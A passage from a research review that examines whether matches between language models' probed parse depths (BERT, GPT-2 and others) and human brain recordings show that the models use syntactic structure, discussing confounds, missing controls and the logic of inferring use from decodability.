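| The start of a phrase | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
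| Nouns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Verbs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parse depth | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A unit that only detects nouns has the same peaks as one that marks the start of each phrase. A verb detector seems to follow both phrases and sentences. A unit whose activation equals the parse depth has no phrase rhythm, so the method would label it a sentence unit without revealing that it measures depth.

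An and colleagues knew of this problem. They cite Frank and Yang's 2018 finding that regularities in the words alone can produce peaks at these rates, and they meant their scrambled text to deal with it. But scrambling also stops nouns and verbs from recurring at fixed positions, so a noun detector loses its rhythm just as a phrase detector does. An and colleagues describe the control as isolating the syntactic and lexical contributions, without separating the two. Trees could still be responsible for the peaks, since according to *The structure and statistics of language jointly shape cross-frequency neural dynamics*, features of a tree such as a word's depth and the number of brackets can produce this kind of response by themselves.

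An and colleagues also tried more natural sentences, each eight or nine words or syllables long. With eight, they found peaks at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz. With nine, the peaks moved to about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. They suggest that these reflect common groupings of two or three words or characters, and a pause near the middle of the sentence. But the peaks could have a simpler explanation. They are all multiples of the rate at which sentences arrive, so a unit that responded only to the first word of each sentence would produce all of them.

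### Comparing the rhythms with the brain

An and colleagues recorded from electrodes implanted deep in the brains of 26 native Chinese speakers while they listened to streams of four-syllable sentences or two-syllable phrases. At each recording site, or channel, the researchers measured how consistent the rhythm's timing was from trial to trial.

An and colleagues found both sentence and phrase channels in the brain, but arranged differently from the units in the networks. Phrase channels became rarer from the auditory cortex towards the inferior frontal gyrus, while sentence channels became more common. Across brain regions, the prevalence of the two types was not significantly correlated. In the networks, layers with many sentence units also had many phrase units, with reported correlations from 0.754 for GPT-2 to 0.994 for both versions of Google's Gemma. They conclude that the brain separates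 the two levels while networks process them together. However, the brain correlation was based on only 12 regions in each hemisphere, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation.

The researchers then used RSA. They divided the material into six conditions, calculated how similar the frequency patterns were for each pair of conditions, and correlated the results for each layer with those for each brain channel. For each layer, they averaged the correlations of the 100 best-matching channels. As a check, they also built an encoding model that predicted the rhythm at each channel from the network's. These are the scores for the sentence material:

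| Model | RSA, left hemisphere | RSA, right hemisphere | Encoding model, left | Encoding model, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.654 | 0.442 | 0.487 | 0.371 |
| Gemma | 0.582 | 0.411 | 0.467 | 0.364 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.644 | 0.450 | 0.469 | 0.371 |
| Llama 2 | 0.645 | 0.439 | 0.472 | 0.364 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.514 | 0.405 | 0.463 | 0.365 |
| GLM-4 | 0.630 | 0.445 | 0.471 | 0.367 |

All six models match the left hemisphere better than the right, as one might expect if the match reflects language. However, for three of them (Gemma, Gemma 2 and GLM-4), the best-matching region on the left is the primary auditory cortex, which mainly analyses sound.

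The scores look high partly because An and colleagues chose the channels by the same correlation that they then averaged. Six conditions give only 15 pairs, and correlations over 15 pairs vary a lot by chance. If 2,000 channels had no relation to the model and the pairs were independent, the best 100 channels would still average about 0.53. With 1,000 channels, they would average about 0.46. If the researchers ranked the channels separately in each hemisphere, as they did for the encoding model, the hemisphere with more electrodes would have an advantage. They don't mention equalising the number of electrodes, so the left-hemisphere result is less secure than its consistency across models suggests.

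The evidence for a difference between Gemma and Gemma 2 is weaker still. Under RSA, Gemma 2 leads by 0.062 on sentences. An and colleagues attribute this lead to improvements in its architecture, but they did not test that explanation. In the encoding model, the lead falls to 0.002 on sentences and disappears on phrases, where both models score 0.465. A gap that shrinks this much under a second method is poor evidence that one model is more brain-like. An and colleagues describe the trends from the two methods as essentially identical. The order of the models is the same on sentences, but on phrases the encoding model reverses the order of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

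Even a secure match would not be evidence about parse trees, because the six conditions differ in the type of material, such as sentences, phrases or scrambled text, and do not include sentences with the same rhythm but different trees. In the garden-path experiment, by contrast, Lyu and colleagues compared individual sentences whose first verb could occupy different places in the tree.

### Further studies from 2025 and 2026

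*Far from the Shallow* (2025) uses probes only to choose layers. The researchers found which layers of a language model best encode features of words, syntax, meaning and reasoning. They then removed from each layer's hidden states whatever the lower-level representations could predict, which left four nearly independent sets of vectors. They used these vectors to predict signals from electrodes on the brain's surface, recorded while neurosurgical patients listened to natural speech.

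The reasoning vectors explained activity that the word, syntax and meaning vectors did not, and their effect peaked later, at about 350 to 400 milliseconds. The syntax vectors are therefore linked to a fairly early response, unlike the late effect of dependency trees in the work by Orhan and colleagues. The two studies may be measuring different things. The syntax vectors are what remains of a layer's hidden state after information about words is subtracted, rather than a recovered parse, so they can include meaning as well as syntax.

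*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports more detailed recordings, taken from single neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex of people who were speaking. Some neurons represented parts of speech or the grammatical relationships between words, while others tracked the higher-order structure of the sentence. The abstract mentions natural language processing models but not whether they supplied a parse, hidden states or both, so we can't yet tell from this finding whether a probe's tree matches what those neurons represent. The finding also concerns speakers, who already have some idea of what they are going to say, whereas listeners have to work out the structure.

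In *Local Syntactic Structure Emerges in Predictive Neural Decoding*, Tavano and Iaia (2026) worked in the opposite direction, decoding seven syntactic measures from MEG recordings of 25 people. The measures, which include tree depth and the number of unfinished branches, describe the syntactic tree itself and do not come from a probe. Adding statistics on which values tend to follow which in a corpus of English text improved the decoding of memory-related measures, such as depth. The improvement occurred mostly when the statistics covered nearby context.

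Tavano and Iaia conclude that humans and language models "radically differ" because humans rely on local context and models on non-local context. But their abstract describes no measurements from a language model, so their data support only the claim about humans.

Jia (2026) got a much more negative result in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, which reanalyzed two sets of intracranial recordings and one of MEG. Jia tested whether features from language models predict brain activity better than control features do. One control shifted the real features in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. Others used random numbers, some of which varied as smoothly over time as the real features. The real features beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they never beat both the baseline and the best control. None of the 146 final comparisons, which combined several kinds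 of test, counted as evidence of alignment.

This doesn't show that brains and language models have no structure in common. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive prediction score, so there was little successful prediction that the controls could account for. Requiring a model to beat the best of several controls is also strict, because one control may do well by luck. Jia did show that the method can detect some real effects. For example, patterns from one recording run matched those from another in one of the intracranial datasets.

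Jia tested features of language models in general, not parse depths, so the result does not contradict the match that Lyu and colleagues found. The controls matter more for the work by Orhan and colleagues, who also predicted intracranial recordings of continuous speech. A tree vector that changes slowly from word to word could fit slow changes in brain activity even if it were misaligned with the sentence. Neither of their abstracts mentions shifting the vectors in time to test for this.

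## What else could produce a match between parse depth and brain activity?

The match that Lyu and colleagues found between BERT's parse depths and brain activity could come from something else that varies with the depths. Word meaning is the most serious candidate.

### The words vary, but the tree hardly does

The 120 garden-path sentences all have the same structure. Lyu and colleagues note that a tree gives words in the same position the same depth whenever the reading is the same. The annotated depths for a given reading therefore don't vary across sentences at the first verb or the preposition. An RDM built from them would contain only zeros, so it couldn't correlate with anything.

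The main verb is a slight exception, because 15 of the 60 sets have an auxiliary there. In "was covered", the usual schemes treat "covered" as the root, so "was" has depth 1 instead of 0. With prepositions as heads, as in the probe's training data, the two possible depth vectors are:

```
without auxiliary:   (2, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 0)
with auxiliary:      (2, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 1)
```

The cosine distance between them is only 0.008, compared with 0.255 between the two readings of "The dog found". But the auxiliaries could matter in another way, because they divide the sentences into groups of 30 and 90, so 2,700 of the 7,140 pairs compare an auxiliary with a main verb. Brain activity may differ between the two simply because auxiliaries are short and common and carry little meaning.

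The annotated tree therefore can't be the source of the match. Nearly all the variation in BERT's depths comes from the particular words, as Lyu and colleagues intended. "King" might lower the depth of "found" by making the active reading more likely, but it might also change that depth for reasons unrelated to the reading, as must have happened with the depth of "The".

The main verb helps somewhat to separate these possibilities. Once listeners have heard "was" and revised their reading, "found" should have depth 2 in every sentence. BERT's depths still vary at that point, and the variation still matches brain activity. Listeners may not have fully revised some of the sentences, but word content would explain the match without that assumption.

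Lyu and colleagues also recorded 60 unambiguous sentences with the same nouns, in which the first verb can only belong to a relative clause, but they left these out of the brain analysis. They would make a good test, because if BERT's depths for them matched brain activity just as well, differences between the active and passive readings could not explain the match.

### How much of a network's match comes from words?

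In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of a sentence matter most when a network's hidden states predict brain activity. They used fMRI recordings of 10 people reading 627 sentences in short passages. They fitted an encoding model to predict these recordings from the hidden states that GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, produced for the same sentences. Then they gave the network altered sentences and checked how well its hidden states still predicted the brain's response to the originals.

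One original was "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". Reversed, it began "pollen produce that plants local".

| What the network received | Correlation between predicted and actual activity |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| The sentence with one word swapped with its neighbour | 0.32 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| The words in reverse order | 0.27 |
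| Only the nouns and pronouns | 0.21 |
| A different sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Only the function words, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing the sentence destroyed most of its grammar but lowered the correlation by only about a quarter. Removing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs lowered it by about 83%. Word content therefore mattered much more than word order, although even one swap in word order lowered the score significantly.

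Kauf and colleagues fitted the encoding model on a random 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest, so sentences from one passage usually ended up in both sets. fMRI signals change slowly, so two images taken seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. This similarity can improve a model's predictions if its inputs identify the passage a sentence came from. Content words like "beekeeper" and "pollen" identify the passage in any order, so the random splits may have exaggerated the advantage of content over word order.

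Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain*, built a set of features that contained no language. The features only gave neighbouring sentences in a passage similar values and sentences in different passages dissimilar ones. With shuffled splits, they predicted the same fMRI data better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 62.7% in the other.

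Feghhi and colleagues then kept each passage entirely on one side of the split and added simple features one group at a time. The table gives the percentage of GPT2-XL's explained variation that each set of features could also account for:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| + a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2 | 90.1 |
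| + a vector for the sense of each word in context | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| + sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

The conclusion that words matter most therefore still holds with the better split. Structure adds only 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points, although it might have added more if it had been entered before the word vectors. The total being divided is also small, because GPT2-XL alone explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in these recordings.

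To measure the structure of each sentence, they averaged GPT2-XL's hidden states over 100 sentences with the same structure but different words, so that the effects of particular words would largely cancel. If we averaged BERT's depths this way in the parse-depth study, almost no differences between the garden-path sentences would be left to compare with brain activity, because those sentences all share one structure.

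These results come from whole hidden states, and a probe discards much of what hidden states contain, so word content may contribute less to BERT's depths than it did to GPT2-XL's match. Testing this requires controlling for word content. Lyu and colleagues could build an RDM from fixed vectors for the nouns and verbs, control for it, and check how much of the match with depth remains, but they report no such control.

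### Replies to the critique

Feghhi and colleagues criticised an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues of brain scores, which measure how well a network predicts brain activity. Their critique reanalysed all three of the study's datasets. In one, people listened to stories during fMRI, and GPT2-XL predicted their brain activity no better than chance once the train-test splits were corrected.

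The later version of this work, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It found that networks that predicted the next word better did not reliably have higher brain scores, contrary to one of the 2021 study's main results. Word position, word rate and fixed word vectors together accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. The paper also identified eight studies that had used shuffled splits, and reported that only Kauf and colleagues had clearly stated this.

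In a review of the 2025 preprint in *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed with the criticism of shuffled splits but warned against extending it to the whole field. The three datasets are small, with 5 to 10 participants each, and two of them use short or isolated sentences that give a language model little context. Nastase also listed many studies that had kept neighbouring data together. One, by Caucheteux and King, found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in fMRI recordings of 100 people and MEG recordings of 95. Feghhi and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features could be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

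*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between hidden states and fMRI remain after dimensionality reduction and under new similarity measures, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. These results make a statistical accident less likely, but a network trained on human language learns word meaning as well as grammar, so they don't favour either as the source of the correlations.

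Shuffled splits can't explain the match with BERT's parse depths, because RSA fits no weights to the brain data and so doesn't need separate training and test sets. But Lyu and colleagues' result is still subject to the more general concern that simple features can account for most of a match that looks like evidence of something sophisticated.

### Surprisal

Brain activity also depends on how expected a word is, so surprise at "was" could explain part of the match between brain activity and the change in the first verb's depth.

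Lyu and colleagues don't report controlling for surprisal itself, but in their reply to the reviewers they control for something close to it, the probability that people would continue with a main verb. This barely changed the match between brain activity and BERT's depth vector. The average probabilities correspond to surprisals of about 0.6 bits for the "found" sentences and 3.1 bits for the "walked" ones. The result is some evidence that surprise doesn't fully explain the match. However, they did not apply the control to the change in the first verb's depth, where surprise is the most obvious alternative explanation. The control also measures only how expected *any* main verb was, not the surprisal of the particular word, which a language model could supply.

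Measures of syntactic structure can help to predict brain activity even when the analysis also includes surprisal. *Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening* used fMRI recordings of 16 people retelling a television episode and 36 people listening to one of the retellings. Its regression included surprisal, word frequency, word rate and syllable rate alongside measures of phrase structure, and the structural measures still helped to predict brain activity. This doesn't show whether the effect of BERT's depths would also survive a control for surprisal.

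If the match disappeared after controlling for surprisal, that result would also be hard to interpret. Slaats et al. (2024) test the idea that people use statistical information about words to build the structure of a sentence. If people do this, surprisal is partly a cause of the structure listeners arrive at, and controlling for it would also remove some of the real effect of structure.

### Word position and sound

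One of the datasets that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed came from five patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain, who read eight-word sentences. Features that encoded only a word's position in the sentence accounted for 81.6% of what GPT2-XL explained. Activity in this dataset changes steadily over a sentence, possibly because meaning accumulates, and a network that keeps track of word order can predict that trend without representing any grammar.

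The garden-path experiment avoids this problem. Every sentence starts with "The", a single noun, a verb and a three-word prepositional phrase, so the first verb is always the third word, the preposition the fourth and the main verb the seventh. Each comparison is between words in the same position, so position can't explain differences between them. The time before each of these words still varies, because some nouns and verbs take longer to say, and a slow trend in brain activity could reflect that.

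Sound is harder to rule out. Tezcan, Weissbart and Martin (2023), in *A tradeoff between acoustic and linguistic feature encoding in spoken language comprehension*, describe how brain activity follows changes in the loudness of speech as well as linguistic units such as words. BERT never receives the sound, but its depths could still correlate with the sound because both depend on the words. Suppose two sentences have "in" after the verb and a third has "near". The first two will sound more alike at that point, and BERT may also give their prepositions more similar depths. If so, brain activity that reflected only sound would still match the depths.

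Using one speaker with neutral intonation doesn't remove differences between the sounds of words. To control for those differences, the researchers would need an RDM built from the recordings, for example from their loudness over time, and they don't report using one.

### Unfinished phrases in memory

Memory load could also produce a match, because the passive reading leaves the listener waiting for the main verb. In intracranial recordings of people reading, Nelson and colleagues (2017) found that activity in many language areas rose with each new word and dropped when words could be joined into a phrase. Activity like this might reflect the number of phrases held in memory, whether or not the brain represents depth.

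The garden-path sentences can't separate the two, for a reason that goes beyond the difficulty of counting phrases in an ambiguous sentence. Let *p* be the probability that a listener has adopted the passive reading, and suppose that this reading leaves one more phrase unfinished than the active one, which leaves *k*:

```
expected depth of "found"         =  0 × (1 − p) + 2 × p          =  2p
expected number of open phrases   =  k × (1 − p) + (k + 1) × p    =  k + p
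```

The difference in depth between any two sentences is exactly twice the difference in their number of open phrases, so the two measures rank every pair of sentences in the same order and have the same rho with brain activity. If BERT's depths still matched brain activity after we controlled for the number of open phrases, the remaining match would come from the part of BERT's estimates that is unrelated to *p*, so it would not support the idea that depth reflects the reading.

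Researchers would need sentences in which depth and memory load don't rise and fall together. In "The dog chased the cat that ate the rat", depth increases from 0 at "chased" to 3 at "rat", but no earlier noun is still without its verb. Whether the memory load is light depends on how people parse. Someone who joined words only after a phrase was complete would have to hold most of this sentence in memory until the end.

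### A parser that works from text alone

Researchers can predict brain activity from syntax without a language model. In *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain* (2025), Coopmans and colleagues counted how many phrases a parser would add at each word to the phrase-structure trees of Dutch stories. The count depends on the parsing strategy, because a top-down parser adds a phrase before its first word, while a bottom-up parser adds it once the phrase is complete. "The dog found the ball" contains four phrases: the sentence, "the dog", "found the ball" and "the ball".

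| Phrases added at each word | The | dog | found | the | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom-up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Coopmans and colleagues compared the counts from three parsing strategies with slow rhythms in MEG recordings of people listening to stories. The top-down counts fitted best in inferior frontal and superior temporal regions, which suggests that these regions build structure predictively. They caution that this result doesn't show what computations the regions carry out.

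If an ordinary parser can predict brain activity, a match with BERT's depths is evidence of something special about BERT only if those depths do better than a parser's. A parser that ignored the particular words would be too weak a baseline, because it would give every garden-path sentence the same depths. It would need to know how verbs behave. In VALEX, the "found" verbs take a direct object 71% of the time on average and the "walked" verbs 44%. Suppose that the passive reading starts with a probability of 5% and never has an object after the verb. When "in" arrives instead of an object, Bayes' rule gives:

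```
"found":    0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.29) = 0.15    expected depth 0.31
"walked":   0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.56) = 0.09    expected depth 0.17
```

If the starting probability depended on the noun, "dog" and "king" would differ too. Every sentence would then have a graded depth, calculated without using hidden states. Lyu and colleagues had most of the data needed for this in the word counts behind their passive index, but they did not turn those counts into depths.

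### Which controls are missing?

The table summarises the controls in the parse-depth study. Lyu and colleagues have published their preprocessed recordings and analysis scripts, so other researchers could add several of the missing controls without a new experiment.

| Rival explanation | Control in the study | Control still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The annotated tree | All sentences share one structure | Separate analysis of sentences with an auxiliary |
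| Word content | None | RDM from fixed word vectors; unambiguous sentences |
| Surprisal | Probability of a main verb, for the depth vector only | Surprisal of each word, including for the change in depth |
| Word position | Same number of words before each word tested | Time since the sentence began |
| Sound | One speaker with neutral intonation | RDM from the sound recordings |
| Unfinished phrases | None | New sentences that separate depth from memory load |
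| A parser without a language model | None | Depths from a parser that knows how nouns and verbs behave |
| Slow drift in the recordings | Sentence order varied between listeners | None essential |

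## Would a match with the brain show that the network uses the structure?

Suppose researchers had ruled out every rival explanation and BERT's parse depths still matched brain activity. This would show that BERT's hidden states and the brain both contain information about parse depth, but not that BERT uses this information to predict words.

```
sentence ─┬─> hidden states ─┬─> probe ─> parse depths ─┐
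          │                  │                          ├─ match
          │                  └─> predicted words        │
          │                                             │
          └─> brain activity ───────────────────────────┘
```

The sentence affects both the hidden states and brain activity. The hidden states then go to the probe, which the researchers added, and to the rest of the network, which predicts the words. RSA compares the depths that the probe recovers with brain activity, and doesn't use the path from the hidden states to the predicted words.

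The comparison leaves out a large part of BERT, because Lyu and colleagues took their depths from layers 12 to 16 of 24. Deleting layers 17 to 24 would stop BERT from predicting words properly, but it would not change any depth estimate or rho.

### A hidden state with two numbers

A toy network is enough to prove that a match doesn't imply use. Its hidden state for a sentence fragment is a pair of numbers, (a, d). The probe reads d, which is the depth of the first verb. The network's output is the probability that the next word is "was", and it depends only on a:

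```
probability of "was" = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))
```

Suppose that activity at some place in the brain is always ten times d.

| Fragment | a | d | Brain activity | Probability of "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog found in the park" | 1 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.73 |
| "The king found in the park" | 0 | 1.1 | 11 | 0.50 |
| "The dog walked in the park" | −1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.27 |
| "The king walked in the park" | −2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 |

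The differences in d are in the same order as the differences in brain activity, so rho is 1. If we set d to 0 in every fragment, the match disappears but the four probabilities don't change. If we set a to 0 instead, every probability becomes 0.50 and the match stays perfect.

A second network could have the same hidden states but an output that depends on d instead of a, so that, unlike the first, it uses parse depth. The probe's output is the same for both networks, so they match the brain equally well. Comparing that output with brain recordings therefore can't show which network uses parse depth, however precise the recordings are.

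Comparing the probe's depths with the first network's output wouldn't settle the question either. In the table, the probability of "was" rises with d even though the network doesn't use d, because sorting the fragments by a happens to give the same order as sorting them by d.

Larger networks can also contain numbers like d. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe describe how to add neurons to a trained network with arbitrary incoming connections and no effect on later layers. These neurons change the distances between hidden states but leave the output the same for every input. They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activity for 1,024 images until a plot of that activity showed two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

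We don't expect ordinary training to produce these constructions, so they show only what is possible. The experiments by Ravichander and colleagues are better evidence that networks keep unused information in practice, because their networks retained a "c" that was useless for their task.

### A structure that the network uses and the brain lacks

A network can also use d without matching the brain. If brain activity in the example followed something unrelated to d, the second network would not match the brain, yet deleting d would change its output.

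BERT could be in this position because it can read ahead. Given the whole sentence "The dog found in the park was covered in mud" with one word blanked out, BERT might use the fact that "found" has depth 2 to fill in the blank. It can work out this depth partly from "was". A listener who has only just reached "found" has not heard "was" yet, so the brain can't have settled on depth 2 for the same reason. Brain activity at "found" might then show no match with a depth on which BERT relied heavily. (Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving BERT growing fragments.)

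Two systems can also do the same job by different means. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of two clocks that look identical from the outside, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. We can't learn how one works by opening the other. A language model might likewise rely on a form of sentence structure that no brain uses, so a failure to match the brain doesn't prove that the model leaves the structure unused.

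### Arguing backwards from a match

Guest and Martin use the clocks in a broader criticism of how researchers compare networks with brains. They formalize a common argument. Its first premise is that if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do. Its second premise is that the model correlates, and its conclusion is that the model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but they reject the first premise because very different mechanisms can produce the same data. The defensible premise is the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it should correlate with human data. Inferring from this premise and a correlation that the model does what humans do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

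They also point out that researchers apply the faulty premise selectively. If the premise were true, a model that doesn't do what humans do couldn't correlate with human data. But when an image classifier makes a bizarre mistake that no person would make, researchers tend to conclude that the model needs adjusting and still treat the correlation as meaningful.

Suppose the depths should match if BERT and the brain both use parse depth. The corresponding mistake would be to observe a match and conclude that BERT uses parse depth. This inference is invalid, but scientists often reason from an effect to a probable cause, and a match could still make it more probable that BERT does. Guest and Martin reply that probabilistic arguments also need the right causal relationship between the model and the data. Here, that means explaining why a match would be more likely if BERT used parse depth than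 if it didn't.

### Readable is not the same as read

Neuroscientists had a similar debate about decoding information from the brain. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They argue that a decoder can rely on differences in the data that the brain does not use.

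The best defence of the dictum is that most decoders are linear. Neurons can plausibly combine their inputs linearly, so the rest of the brain should also be able to extract whatever a linear decoder can. A similar argument could support structural probes, since the next layer of a transformer also multiplies hidden states by matrices. But this argument shows at most that the next layer could extract the depths that the probe recovers.

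Ritchie and colleagues add that even linear decoders pick up almost any difference between conditions. In one fMRI study they cite, decoding accuracy was 86% in the primary visual cortex but only 65% in V5/MT+, the region specialised for motion. Earlier work had found the same pattern for motion direction. High accuracy therefore doesn't show where the brain uses the information. Likewise, layer 14's high root accuracy doesn't show that BERT uses parse depth in that layer, if it uses parse depth at all.

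Some philosophers define representation partly by use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, which require that activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task. A match between the probe and the brain is direct evidence only about whether the activations carry the information.

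### The brain has its own gap

Likewise, brain activity may vary with parse depth without the brain using that variation to understand the sentence. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) distinguish between information that an experimenter can read from a recording and information that other parts of the brain can receive. They argue that neuroscientists often report the first as the second.

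Maps in the visual cortex illustrate the difference. Neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring neurons, so an experimenter can work out where an object is from where the activity is. But it is not obvious how one part of the brain could detect that two neurons in another part are side by side. An observer could use the maps in the brain of DF, a patient with brain damage, to work out where objects are in relation to each other, but DF is severely impaired at judging those relations.

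EEG and MEG raise a further doubt because they measure fields that large numbers of neurons produce together, and these fields may have no function. de-Wit and colleagues compare this possibility to steam rising from a factory, but they also cite laboratory evidence that such fields can influence neurons. The RDM in the parse-depth study is even further from anything a brain could use, since it compares a listener's responses to 120 sentences heard at different times. The response patterns behind it may matter to the brain, but the RDM alone can't show this.

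Checking whether the decoded information predicts behaviour can help show whether the brain uses it. De-Wit and colleagues describe an fMRI experiment in which people sorted shapes into three categories. The category could be decoded from several visual regions, but the decoder's mistakes tended to coincide with the participants' own only in the lateral occipital cortex. The information in the other regions may not have contributed directly to the decision. Ritchie and colleagues caution that even a link with behaviour doesn't establish that the brain uses the information, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with whatever guides the behaviour, as d does with a in the toy network.

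They would put more trust in a model of how people use the information. In one example, people categorised an object faster when the brain response to it lay further from a decoder's boundary between two categories, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. Researchers could run a similar test for parse depth by checking whether listeners understand "was" more quickly when the depth decoded from their brain activity for "found" is already close to 2.

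That test would require the sentence, the brain activity and the behaviour to come from the same trial. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* recommends this combination for studies of categorisation. But in the parse-depth study, the sentence completions and the brain recordings came from different people.

Even if the brain and the network both use the information, they may use it in different forms. A simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This works because each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number. But a procedure for adding decimal digits would fail on binary digits. A match between parse depths and brain activity could hide a similar difference.

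### Why a match might still count for something

The best argument for the inference is convergence. People have to work out who did what from a stream of words, and a language model has to predict words from their context. Both have limited resources, and sentence structure could help with both tasks. If two such different systems arrive at the same measure of structure, perhaps that is because it is useful, since it would be more of a coincidence for both to carry it for no reason.

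*Not all solutions are created equal* contains some formal support for this argument. Braun, Grant and Saxe asked what would force a two-layer linear network to drop information that is irrelevant to its task. Doing well on new data doesn't force this, and neither does coping with noisy inputs. Coping with random noise in the network's own weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is:

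```
expected error = (1/2P) × (sum of squared hidden activity
                           + sum of squared output weights + constant)
```

P is the number of training examples. An unused number such as d has an output weight of zero, but noise shifts that weight slightly, so d affects the output and causes errors. In the four fragments above, the squares of a sum to 6 and the squares of d sum to 3.87. Removing d reduces the total hidden activity from 9.87 to 6 without changing what the network computes when there is no noise. A linear network that minimises this error would therefore not keep d.

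Simulations with nonlinear networks agreed with this result. When the researchers added noise to the weights, networks with extra, unused neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals. Braun, Grant and Saxe suggest that training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect, and that this could explain why brains and networks sometimes have similar representations. They call this a bias of particular systems, not a general principle. Nobody has shown that this bias is strong enough in BERT to remove unused information about parse depth.

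A match with the brain also doesn't show what information the brain and the language model share. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, compared versions of GPT-2 that received a story's words in normal or scrambled order. They designed the comparison to cancel out the effects of individual words and of how well each version predicted the next word. Some of the match with fMRI recordings remained in two language regions. Merlin and Toneva think this remaining match reflects information that depends on several words together, which includes the meanings of phrases as well as syntax.

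In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) favour meaning as the explanation for the match between models and the brain. They found that a layer predicts brain activity better when its hidden states vary along more independent dimensions, which they take as a sign that the layer is building abstract features. Training models to predict brain activity increased both the number of dimensions and the amount of meaning in the hidden states. If they are right, brains and language models may converge on what a sentence means, and parse depth may be recoverable from both because meaning and structure are related. The convergence argument would then support the claim that both systems use meaning, but would give much weaker support to the claim that both use parse depth.

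### How far should a match change our minds?

Bayes' rule makes the size of the effect explicit. Suppose that before seeing any brain data we give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that BERT uses parse depth. Suppose also that a match has a probability of 0.8 if BERT uses it and 0.6 if it doesn't. After a match, the probability of use is:

```
(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57
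```

The match raises the probability that BERT uses parse depth from 0.50 to 0.57, assuming a match has probability 0.8 if BERT uses depth and 0.6 if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but there is a good reason to keep 0.8 and 0.6 close together. The probe already showed that parse depth is decodable from BERT, so once the confounds are removed, the comparison mainly tests whether brain activity also varies with parse depth. That is a fact about people, and it wouldn't change if someone rewired BERT's later layers to ignore depth. BERT's use of depth can make a match more likely only indirectly, for example because useful structures tend to appear in both systems, or because a network that relies on depth has to estimate it more accurately.

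The result depends mainly on how likely a match would be without use:

| Probability of a match if BERT doesn't use depth | Probability of use after a match |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 |

Repeating the experiment adds very little evidence that BERT uses parse depth, because the matches are not independent. If BERT contains an unused parse depth that happens to match the brain, it will contain the same one in the next experiment. After one match, a second is therefore almost certain whether or not BERT uses depth. If the matches were independent, each with a probability of 0.8 if BERT uses depth and 0.6 if it doesn't, ten of them would raise the probability of use from 0.5 to 0.95.

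### What would pull the two probabilities apart?

Researchers could make it harder for a network to carry information that it doesn't use, for example by training a language model with noise in its weights, and then test whether its parse depths still match the brain. If the result for linear networks extends to language models, the noise would tend to remove parse depths that the model doesn't use, so a match that remained would be stronger evidence that the model uses them.

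A more detailed match would also help, such as brain activity that reflects the same wrong parses a probe finds in the network. Any two systems that contain the correct parse will agree on it, however they arrived at it and whatever they do with it. Shared errors would be more surprising, and would suggest that the two systems work out structure in similar ways. That would make the convergence argument more plausible, although the same misleading words could have led both systems to the error.

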